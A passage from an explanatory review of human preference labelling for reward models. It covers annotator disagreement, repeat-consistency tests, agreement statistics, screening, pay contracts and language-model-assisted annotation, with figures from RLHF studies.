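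The running result is weaker evidence than it looks, because running takes a long time to learn and the researchers measured these policies after only 20,000 steps of training on the new reward. Both ratios may be near 1 because even the policy trained on the true reward had barely begun to run. The later rounds give the conclusion some support, since human and synthetic policies performed about equally well up to step 190,000 in all three tasks. After that, the largest gap was in standing, which also had the least matching over the whole of training. With only three tasks, this could be a coincidence, but disagreement may matter more once labelling stops.

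*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) provides separate support. Eight people rated clips individually and often gave different ratings to behaviours with similar true rewards, but policies trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared human and synthetic labels on seven datasets of recorded robot behaviour. The average score was 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with synthetic ones, and most of the difference came from two datasets featuring a simulated walker.

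The Atari and walker studies differ on when human labels are worse. Ibarz and colleagues found contractors clearly behind in three games, even though labelling continued throughout training. Metcalf and colleagues found the crowd ahead after one round and roughly level until labelling stopped. The reward models were then frozen, as in the Atari test, and the crowd's held up less well.

They also point to different causes. Random mistakes were part of the explanation in Montezuma's Revenge, but a majority vote removes most of them. If each of 50 people independently picks the right clip three times in four, the majority is wrong on fewer than one pair in a thousand. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to guide a policy once it comes close to the target behaviour. Yet agreement within the crowd rose over the same period, from 0.1 to 0.45 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance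 and 1 is perfect agreement. People may have shared an idea of the task that differed from the programmed reward, which would explain why they agreed more even though the reward model was worse. For instance, the policy that was meant to learn walking from their labels learned to run, with both feet off the ground at once.

Training only on pairs that the crowd found clear did not help either. After the first round, the researchers compared training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement with training on 100 random pairs. The high-agreement pairs gave worse results for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), but slightly better results for running (1.08 against 1.01). The 100 pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on all three tasks.

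## Telling mistakes, differences of aim and weak preferences apart

An Atari contractor who pressed the wrong key and one who deliberately marked down a death both produced labels that contradicted the game's score. Collecting more labels will dilute the mistake but won't remove the deliberate penalty for dying, so a designer who finds such labels needs to know why people gave them.

### Why a label can differ from the expert's

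Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood pressure tablets. One answer is a short, friendly yes. The other is longer and warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some blood pressure tablets less effective. A pharmacist, the expert whose judgment sets the standard here, prefers the longer answer. An annotator marks the short one as better, and there are at least four possible reasons why.

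The annotator may have meant to choose the warning and clicked the wrong button. This is random error, and its effect shrinks as labels accumulate because other annotators will make the opposite mistake on other pairs.

An annotator may not know that ibuprofen affects blood pressure. This causes systematic error, because annotators with the same gap in their knowledge tend to make the same mistake, and collecting more labels from them will repeat it. Missing information also causes systematic error, as when a short clip of Pong didn't show whether a hit led to a point.

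Or the annotator may know about the risk but think a chatbot should be brief and leave warnings to the leaflet. This is a difference of aim, like the Atari contractors' penalty for deaths. The label correctly records what the annotator wants. If the company tells annotators to apply the pharmacist's standard, it is choosing between two aims, not correcting a mistake.

Finally, the annotator may have no settled preference. If both answers seem fine but the form requires a choice, the annotator might pick one for its friendly opening and decide for a different reason the next day.

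Annotators can also answer a different question from the one on the form. They may reward a robot's visible effort when the researchers wanted them to judge the outcome. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. All three might agree on which answer is the most informative. Their labels look like a difference of aim, but a clearer question would make their labels agree, which it would not do for people whose aims differ.

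Language researchers have drawn similar distinctions. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" instead of "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be valid. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from annotators' beliefs and experience. This division does not clearly cover annotators who have no view, or errors that all annotators share and that therefore cause no disagreement.

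### What agreement between people can show

Suppose annotators split 60/40 in favour of the short answer about ibuprofen. One possibility is that nobody has a settled view, and each annotator has an independent 60% chance of picking the short answer each time they are asked. Two annotators would then both pick it 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both pick the warning 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so they would agree 52% of the time. By the same calculation, one annotator asked twice would give the same answer both times 52% of the time.

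Everyone may instead be certain, with 60% of annotators always choosing the short answer and 40% always choosing the warning. Two random annotators still agree 52% of the time, but an annotator who answers twice always gives the same answer.

Comparing different people's answers gives 52% in both situations, so researchers can distinguish the two only by asking the same people the same question again. The reward model can't distinguish them either, because it learns only from the overall split.

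*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) concludes more generally that anonymous choices between two options identify only the overall split. We can't tell from them whether people hold lasting opposite views or whether some had to choose when they would have called a tie or declined to answer. Such data alone therefore can't justify treating the disagreement as noise and cleaning the labels, or building different reward models for different users.

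Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each label 70% of answers "safe", and their labels match on 80% of the answers. If they had labeled at random in those proportions, they would have agreed 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, so they achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

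Kappa can't distinguish weak preferences from firm disagreement in the ibuprofen case. When a form shuffles the order of the answers, annotators choose left and right about equally often, so chance agreement is about 50%. Annotators who agree on 52% of such pairs get a kappa of about 0.04 whether they are unsure or certain.

Kappa can also be alarmingly low when nothing is wrong. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was 0, because random verdicts in the same proportions would have agreed just as often.

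### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, with one answer in each pair drawing on stored facts about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Because the participants were themselves the users, they are unlikely to have changed their choices because they didn't know what the user wanted.

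A repeat rate of 68% could arise in at least two ways. People might lean 80/20 towards one answer on every pair, since 0.8² + 0.2² is 0.68, or they might have firm views on 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. Asking about each pair four times would barely separate these explanations, because all four answers would match 41% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second.

Some of the 24 changes may also have been mild, because the form allowed people to say the answers were about the same. Participants who first called an answer "much better" preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on the strong preferences. With 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, the difference between those two rates could be due to chance. The overall rate of 68% also has a margin of error of at least ten points either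 way.

A larger study supports the idea that people are less consistent when a choice is close. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time gives matching answers on 68% of repeats, so the less stable kidney choices were about as stable as the judgements of chatbot answers. All 404 people had passed the attention checks, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for most of the changes.

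Some people who answer a repeated question differently may have changed their minds. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the more the models differed, which random wavering alone wouldn't produce. Some people also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. A designer might want to keep the later answer if someone had thought the question over and ignore it if they were tired. But repeating the question only shows that the answer changed, which is the same in both cases.

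Judgements can be much steadier when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pairs again, after a substantial delay and in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. Staying within one point is a looser standard than choosing the same answer both times, but the result suggests that the instability depends on the question as well as the person.

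Repeating items adds fairly little work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items again, preferably in another session, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. Few projects have done this. The researchers chose their datasets partly because the same person seldom rates the same answer twice in more widely used ones.

### Errors that most people share

Suppose that nine out of ten annotators choose the wrong response because they don't know that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and that every annotator makes the same choice when asked again. Two annotators picked at random agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and every repeat matches. Both tests give high scores although 90% of the labels are wrong. Annotators who always read "helpful" as "supportive" would also pass the repeat test.

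Reading habits can also produce shared errors. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs so that annotators had to uncover it with the mouse as they read. Annotators skipped the later parts of answers more often than the earlier parts. If the ibuprofen warning came in the last sentence, many of them might miss it, and might miss it again if they judged the same pair a second time. Annotators who re-read an answer tended to agree more with each other. Agreement was lower when reading times were long, probably because people spent longer on pairs they were unsure about.

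A gold label from the pharmacist would reveal the error about ibuprofen, but it wouldn't show whether the annotator didn't know about the risk or didn't think it belonged in the answer. Giving annotators more time and a reference book would help distinguish the two. Those who look up ibuprofen and change their choice didn't know about the risk, while those who look it up and still choose the short answer probably have a different aim. A written reason can show the same thing with less effort, since "these are fine together" is a factual mistake, while "the other one is too long" is an objection to length.

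*VariErr NLI* (2024) used annotators' reasons to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences for whether one statement followed from the other, and gave a one-sentence reason for every label. Two months later, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) explains, they judged the pooled labels and reasons under blinded conditions. A label was probably a mistake if annotators rejected their own earlier reason for it. If others accepted the reason for a label they hadn't chosen, that label was probably a legitimate alternative. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports that when two annotators gave the same kind of reason for an item, they had very likely chosen the same label. Disagreement therefore came mostly with different reasoning, which is hard to explain by careless clicks.

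The reasons people give for their choices can also mislead. In the preprint *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and explain their choices. Four times each, when asked to explain, they were shown the answer they had rejected and told they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant praised a swapped-in answer about the morning star as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors.

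The experiment shows that people can write a plausible reason for a choice they never made. But participants who missed a swap may still have had a preference, since they saw only one answer while explaining and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Explanations are probably safer evidence when annotators write them with both answers in view and check them again later, as in the sentence-labelling study.

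### Ten sources of disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer separately, for 12,000 pairs. Setting aside cases where no annotator had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

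The researchers developed ten categories from 100 disagreements in each collection. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more from each collection to see how well they agreed. The table gives the share of disagreements in each category.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
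| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying compared with refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a disagreement could have more than one source. One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the model described itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Annotators who disagreed about this pair may have interpreted the task differently. Where an answer contained an error, some annotators may have missed it or thought it mattered less than others did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error, and that style or unclear prompts influenced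 more than 75% of disagreements.

The researchers inferred these causes by reading the answers, however, not by having the annotators judge the pairs again. If one answer is seven times as long as the other, annotators may split because some firmly want detail and others firmly want brevity, or because nobody cares much. The researchers' classifications agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Better evidence for firm views is that in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

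Forced choices can also create disagreement between people who would accept either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in Malaysia mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer. A form that asked only for the best answer would have hidden this. But the participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, a majority would still have accepted more than one answer for about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure therefore shows how readily participants accepted answers, but not that they agreed on which answers were acceptable.

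### Inconsistent annotators and harm verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't reflect a preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. An answer with no opinion behind it is called a non-attitude.

In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. They attributed 4 to confusion or inattention and 1 to a real but unsettled view. These shares don't measure how common each problem is among all labels, because the sample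 contains only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depends partly on whether the researchers thought the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference, so an inconsistent rating of a greeting counts as a non-attitude almost by definition.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Annotators whose consistency was above the median gave ratings 13 points higher on average than the others. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that gap, although the paper's summary presents the full 13 points as the effect of filtering.

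The researchers measured consistency here by comparing the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread of an equal number of that person's ratings drawn at random, rather than by using repeated items. By this measure, someone who rates a mild privacy request 20 and a serious one 90 can look less consistent than someone who rates both 90, but may just be distinguishing between the two requests. That could also explain why the "inconsistent" annotators gave lower ratings on average.

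In simulations with panels of five, majority verdicts changed on 17 prompts when the researchers used only the more consistent half, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The verdicts therefore depend on who is on the panel. This doesn't show that the people the filter removed had no real opinions, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

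### What inconsistent labels can still show

Unstable labels can still be informative in large numbers. If every annotator has a 60% chance of preferring the short ibuprofen answer, that answer will get a majority of 100 labels about 97% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who would choose an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on that preference can be defensible.

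*LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about where advertisements appear in chatbot answers, measured the reliability of its preference data by repeatedly splitting it into random halves. The preferences estimated from each half matched closely, with reliabilities of 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they were not, where 1 is perfect. But both halves came from people using the same form, so any error they shared would appear in both. The averages would also be stable if the annotators formed two groups with fixed, opposite views.

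In PluriHarms, averaging ratings worked for one pair of requests and failed for another. About 90 people rated two differently worded requests about how a security researcher might reverse-engineer an app. Of these, 22% gave the two requests ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual differences nearly cancelled out. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, 24% of annotators gave ratings that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, a gap of about 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this gap to the wording, since they considered the requests equivalent. But only the request with the higher average mentioned ignoring alarms, and some annotators may have thought that made it worse.

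## How far annotators agree with experts, and what raises agreement

A company could grade its annotators by how often they choose the answer that an expert, such as the pharmacist in the ibuprofen example, would choose. In the early language-model projects, the researchers acted as the experts. They labelled some of the annotators' items themselves and counted how often the two sets of labels matched.

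### The first measurements, 2019 to 2022

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to continue stories cheerfully and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied freelance annotators, who picked the best of four texts. Two of the paper's authors later judged a sample of 100 items that five annotators had labelled. On Reddit summaries, an author and an annotator picked the same text 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

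In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) asked closely trained annotators to choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. The annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 73% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that lightly supervised annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time.

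Matches by chance are less likely when choosing one text out of four than when choosing one out of two. The last column of the table therefore applies the same correction as kappa, assuming that guesses would match 25% of the time with four texts and 50% with two.

| Texts judged | People compared | Raw agreement | Share of possible agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story continuations, 2019 (best of four) | Author and annotator | 44% | 25% |
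| | Two annotators | 38% | 17% |
| | Two authors | 62% | 49% |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 (best of four) | Author and annotator | 38% | 17% |
| | Two annotators | 46% | 28% |
| | Two authors | 61% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 (better of two) | Researcher and annotator | 77% | 54% |
| | Two annotators | 72% | 44% |
| | Two researchers | 73% | 46% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two screened annotators | 73% | 45% |
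| | Two unscreened annotators | 77% | 55% |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Researcher and annotator | 63% | 26% |

On Reddit summaries, the people who set the standard agreed with each other about equally well in 2019 and 2020. Their agreement with annotators rose from 17% of what was possible beyond chance to 54%. The summaries and the form of the question also changed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the steadiness of the researchers' own figures suggests that much of the improvement came from the annotators. (The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% as agreement between authors and annotators. The breakdown in its appendix assigns those two figures to pairs of annotators.)

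Some of the freelance annotators' disagreement with Ziegler and colleagues was systematic. For 97% of the Reddit posts and 89% of the news articles, most annotators preferred a summary that copied the first three sentences of the text over one written by a person. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but had not mentioned copying. Copied sentences are quick to check, so an annotator who looked mainly for copying could work fast. The researchers concluded that the annotators were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind. On Reddit summaries, the annotators also agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, as people who share a shortcut would, although the figure for agreement with the researchers has a margin of error of five points.

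### Freelancers and managed teams

The 2019 annotators worked under time pressure because the policy was training while they labelled. By the time Scale AI had identified an unreliable annotator, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. The researchers also had little direct contact with the freelance annotators. They supplied written instructions and about 100 worked examples, and Scale AI handled quality control.

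Stiennon and colleagues managed their annotators directly. They first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few annotators to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for everyone else. Recruits went through paid training on a shared set of pairs. For some pairs, recruits immediately saw which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The researchers kept the recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

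During the work, annotators read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant before reading the original post. This brought out ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare annotators and show them where they differed. The researchers also provided a chat room for questions, office hours and occasional video calls, and they dismissed the weakest performers. To check for drift in the team's standards, they included comparisons between a fixed model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Annotators preferred the human summaries at a roughly constant rate.

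So many changes were made together that nobody can say how much each one contributed. Other projects have tried some of them separately, with mixed results.

### Experts who disagree with each other

Two researchers who had written the instructions together still chose different summaries on 27% of pairs. They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same policy and about 80% when one came from a model and the other from a person. When they had discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion could therefore settle much of their disagreement, perhaps because one of them had missed a detail, though people also give way to colleagues without being persuaded.

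Disagreement among experts limits how well any annotator can score against them. Suppose every pair has a majority answer that each researcher independently gives 84% of the time. Two researchers then agree on 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²), and an annotator who always gave the majority answer would match a single researcher on only 84% of pairs.

This also explains how annotators could agree with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other. Under the same assumptions, an annotator who gives the settled answer 90% of the time matches a researcher 77% of the time. The real annotators weren't necessarily better judges than the researchers, because pairs vary in difficulty and the two agreement figures have margins of error of 2 and 4 points. A single expert's label is clearly an unreliable gold label on close pairs.

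Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, found a similar pattern with comments written by people instead of answers from a model. Six German speakers judged whether comments on political parties' TikTok accounts were hostile to immigrants. Either three or all six of them judged each comment in the test set. A specialist then judged 120 of these comments without seeing the earlier verdicts and matched the majority verdict on 88% of them, a kappa of 0.73. The specialist's kappa with individual annotators averaged 0.65, while the kappa between pairs of annotators averaged 0.47.

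The specialist was thus closer to the typical annotator than the annotators were to each other. This would be expected if annotators shared a standard and made scattered mistakes in applying it, so it supports using the majority's verdict. The study had only one specialist, so it can't show whether a second would have agreed, and the 88% has a margin of error of about six points.

### Screening before the work begins

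An easy screening test removes people who aren't paying attention, but careful annotators still disagree when the answers are close. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well language models follow instructions, the researchers recruited through the website Prolific and accepted only graduates whose previous clients had approved over 99% of their work. Fifty candidates then judged ten pairs in which one answer was plainly better, and had to get at least nine right. Someone guessing would have about a 1% chance of passing. The researchers hired 16 people, whose agreement on the real pairs ranged from about 60% to 74%, depending on the type of task.

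OpenAI's test for InstructGPT was more demanding because it used the researchers' judgement as the standard. Candidates had to agree with the researchers about 75% of the time, both when ranking responses and when flagging text that might provoke strong negative feelings. They also took a writing test and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The threshold was high for rankings. Researchers in the summarisation project agreed with each other on 73% of pairs, so a typical researcher could easily have failed a similar test set by a colleague.

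It is unclear whether the test made the team more consistent. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening, and its members agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened team. The comparison can't show that screening lowered agreement either, because the groups did different work: the second produced no training data. The test may still have helped find people who noticed sensitive content, which was the researchers' main aim.

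Bai and colleagues chose annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the AI, because they expected good writers to judge well and because dialogue was easy to assess by eye. They did not filter annotators by agreement with the researchers, and when they later measured it at 63%, they called it poor. The low agreement resulted partly from the design. As Coyne notes, the researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked one.

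### Asking a clearer question

Changing the annotation form can raise agreement without replacing any annotators. In a first trial, Hakimi and colleagues asked a single question, whether a comment was hostile to immigrants. Agreement was very low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175. To answer, an annotator had to work out in one step what the comment was about, whom it was aimed at and how it treated them.

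The researchers then split the task into two questions. Annotators first judged whether the comment referred to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively, for example through stereotypes or by blaming them for social problems. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. With the new form, six annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 on 200 comments, and groups of three reached 0.43 on another 950. Alpha is another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trials weren't set up to isolate the effect of the form, but the difference is large.

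Splitting the question also showed where the remaining disagreement was. Annotators agreed more on what a comment was about (0.57 to 0.59) than on whether it was negative (0.43 to 0.49). A project manager with figures like these would focus the next revision of the guidelines on how to judge whether a comment is negative.

Comparisons of whole answers are harder to split, because an annotator has to weigh one fault against another. One summary might be accurate but repetitive, while the other reads well but leaves out the main point. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two annotators who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are real.

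They had already abandoned ratings from 1 to 10. Two good annotators could use the scale so differently that their scores weren't comparable without adjustment. Scores also tended to bunch around 7 and 8, so an annotator could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy, without judging the text.

### Gold questions, second labels and discussion

Scale AI checked its freelancers mainly by mixing gold questions in with the real ones. To make the gold questions, it taught the task to a few trusted annotators and kept the items on which several of them agreed. Its software estimated how reliable each freelancer was and adjusted how often that person got a gold question, partly according to the type of item. Scale AI removed freelancers who did badly.

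Gold questions measure agreement with the trusted annotators. If the trusted annotators also favour copied sentences, a freelancer who does the same will pass. Scale AI sometimes checked labels against a small number supplied by Ziegler and colleagues, which could expose a habit shared by freelancers and trusted annotators, but researchers' time is scarce. The gold questions also used text from the original language model, so they became easier to recognise as training changed the policy's writing. The checks also take labour. Ziegler and colleagues reported that, for a short training run, finding good annotators could easily take more work than the labelling itself.

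A second way to check labels is to collect several for the same pair. On the pairs for which Stiennon and colleagues had enough labels, taking the most common of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the annotators' mistakes were independent, and researchers gave the settled answer 84% of the time as in the earlier example, the majority of three would agree with the researchers about 78% of the time. The observed 77% is close to that, which suggests that most of the errors on these pairs were random. But this method needs three times as many labels, and the researchers usually preferred to collect one label each on three different pairs.

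Leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model. The researchers had already dismissed the poorest performers, so this finding applies to an ordinary spread of ability within a managed team and is little evidence about people who click at random. Annotators also rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, and labels given with low confidence were less useful than others but still better than no labels.

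Discussion can correct a label instead of removing it. In the project behind *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second annotator often wrote detailed comments on a finished piece of work, and the first could respond. This is close to adjudication, in which a third person or the two annotators together decide on a final label. Agreement jumped to 95% among researchers who had talked comparisons over, so discussion can make a large difference, but each label discussed takes the time of at least two people. Discussion also hides the original disagreement unless someone keeps the first answers.

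### Paying for careful work

Stiennon and colleagues paid annotators by the hour, which removes the incentive to rush, but an annotator earns the same for careless work until someone notices. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a company could tie pay to quality that it can't observe directly. In the paper's model, an annotator either considers a pair carefully and reports a real preference, or chooses at random. The company benefits from a higher share of careful judgements, but they take the annotator more effort.

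The company first needs a way to tell careful annotators from careless ones. It can check their labels against an expert's, or check whether each annotator is self-consistent. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe expert checks as the main method of quality control today, but argue that these checks work poorly for preferences because a careful annotator's preferences may legitimately differ from the expert's.

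Suppose, for example, that a careful annotator matches the expert on 73% of pairs, the rate at which the summarisation researchers matched each other. An annotator who tosses a coin on half the pairs would match on 61.5%. To tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction, the company would have to check about 180 labels. If a careful annotator always gives the same answer to a repeated pair, the half-careless one would do so 62.5% of the time, and seven repeated pairs would be enough to tell them apart.

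The advantage of repeat checks over checks against the expert depends on careful annotators answering consistently. In the three-day repeat test of chatbot answers, participants made the same choice on 68% of pairs. If careful annotators are no more consistent than that, the half-careless annotator repeats an answer 54.5% of the time, and the company needs about 140 repeats. Repeat checks are then barely better than checks against the expert, and they would not catch an annotator who makes the same mistake every time.

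The second problem is how to turn the result into pay. A binary contract pays a fixed bonus to anyone whose checked work passes a threshold, while a linear contract pays in proportion to average checked quality. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare what each contract is worth to the company with what it could achieve if it saw quality perfectly. If the company checks $n$ labels, and $\mathcal{I}$ measures how much one check reveals about an annotator's quality, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

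$$\frac{1}{\mathcal{I}n} \text{ for a linear contract, and } \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathcal{I}n \log n}} \text{ for a binary one.}$$

A company with a linear contract needs ten times as many checks to reduce the shortfall to a tenth. A company with a binary contract that starts from 100 checks needs more than 50 times as many. An annotator who is safely past a threshold gains nothing by taking more care, and for someone close to it the bonus depends largely on luck. The researchers also prove that no other form of contract reduces the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one.

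The result relies on annotators being able to choose any level of care. Earlier work assumed they choose from a few fixed levels, and under that assumption the binary contract was best, with a shortfall that shrinks exponentially. The formulas describe only how fast the shortfall shrinks as checks are added, not how much a given increase in pay would improve a company's labels.

### Search engines and language models as aids

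The Skywork project, which produced the 26 million training pairs described earlier, is one of the few to have tested how much help annotators need. Before an annotator saw a pair, language models labelled the type of task, whether the choice was objective and whether it was controversial. They also listed what a good answer should offer and wrote a guideline for that pair. Annotators could consult leading language models too, but were not allowed to let one make the decision. For many objective pairs, a language model had already marked each answer correct or incorrect, but the annotator still read the answers before deciding.

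Liu, Zeng and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help, then trained a reward model on the results and averaged its scores on a group of standard tests. The starting model scored 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had the descriptions, and to 74.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and language models.

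Before the experiment, the researchers found that the three sets produced scores that differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators is therefore too small to count as an improvement, while the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is well above that difference. In a related test, filtering the data with language models alone added only 0.1 points.

The researchers also had different combinations of people and language models relabel pairs from the project's gold set. The table gives the share of pairs on which each combination matched the original gold label.

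| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models combined with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

Liu, Zeng and colleagues present these figures as evidence that guided language models do better than people working alone. But the columns measure agreement with the project's own labels, and the people who made those labels could use language models. Other labels made with similar tools should match the project's labels more often, even if they are no more accurate. The examples used to get the highest figures also came from the gold set, so they could teach a model the team's habits as well as the team's standards. Showing how much of the advantage is real would require an independent set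 of answers, such as one checked by outside specialists.

In the table, combining language models with human curation gained six points over unaided people on objective pairs but only one on subjective pairs. This is what we would expect if the tools mainly help with facts and calculations, since a search engine is little help in judging which of two sound answers reads better.

Aids can also introduce errors. In early checks, different language models had strong biases as annotators, especially on questions with several defensible answers or none. An annotator who sees a model's verdict first may adopt its bias. The descriptions were generally good but imperfect. People who reviewed 500 of them accepted the task type in 96% of cases and the judgement of objectivity in 87%, and rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5.

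Human labelling done this way is slow. The team had fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, and they spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in all. Each label cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents.

### Sending hard items to specialists

A specialist's time is most useful on items that other people can't settle, and disagreement among annotators is one way to find them. In the study of TikTok comments, the specialist agreed with the annotators on 96% of the comments on which they were unanimous. The published percentages imply that at least ten of the specialist's 14 disagreements with the majority were on comments that had split the annotators, so reviewing only those comments would have caught most of the verdicts the specialist wanted to change.

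Under such a rule, the pharmacist would never see an error that all the annotators share. A company could guard against this by also sending the pharmacist a random sample of the items on which the annotators all agree, or every item on topics where a confident mistake could do harm.

The reward model's mistakes can also help identify which pairs to label next. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested their reward model on the gold set after each round of training. For every pair it got wrong, they retrieved eight similar unlabelled pairs. They retrieved fewer when it was right but unsure, such as two for a correct prediction made with 75% confidence. Language models labelled the retrieved pairs, but the same procedure could choose pairs for specialists to label.

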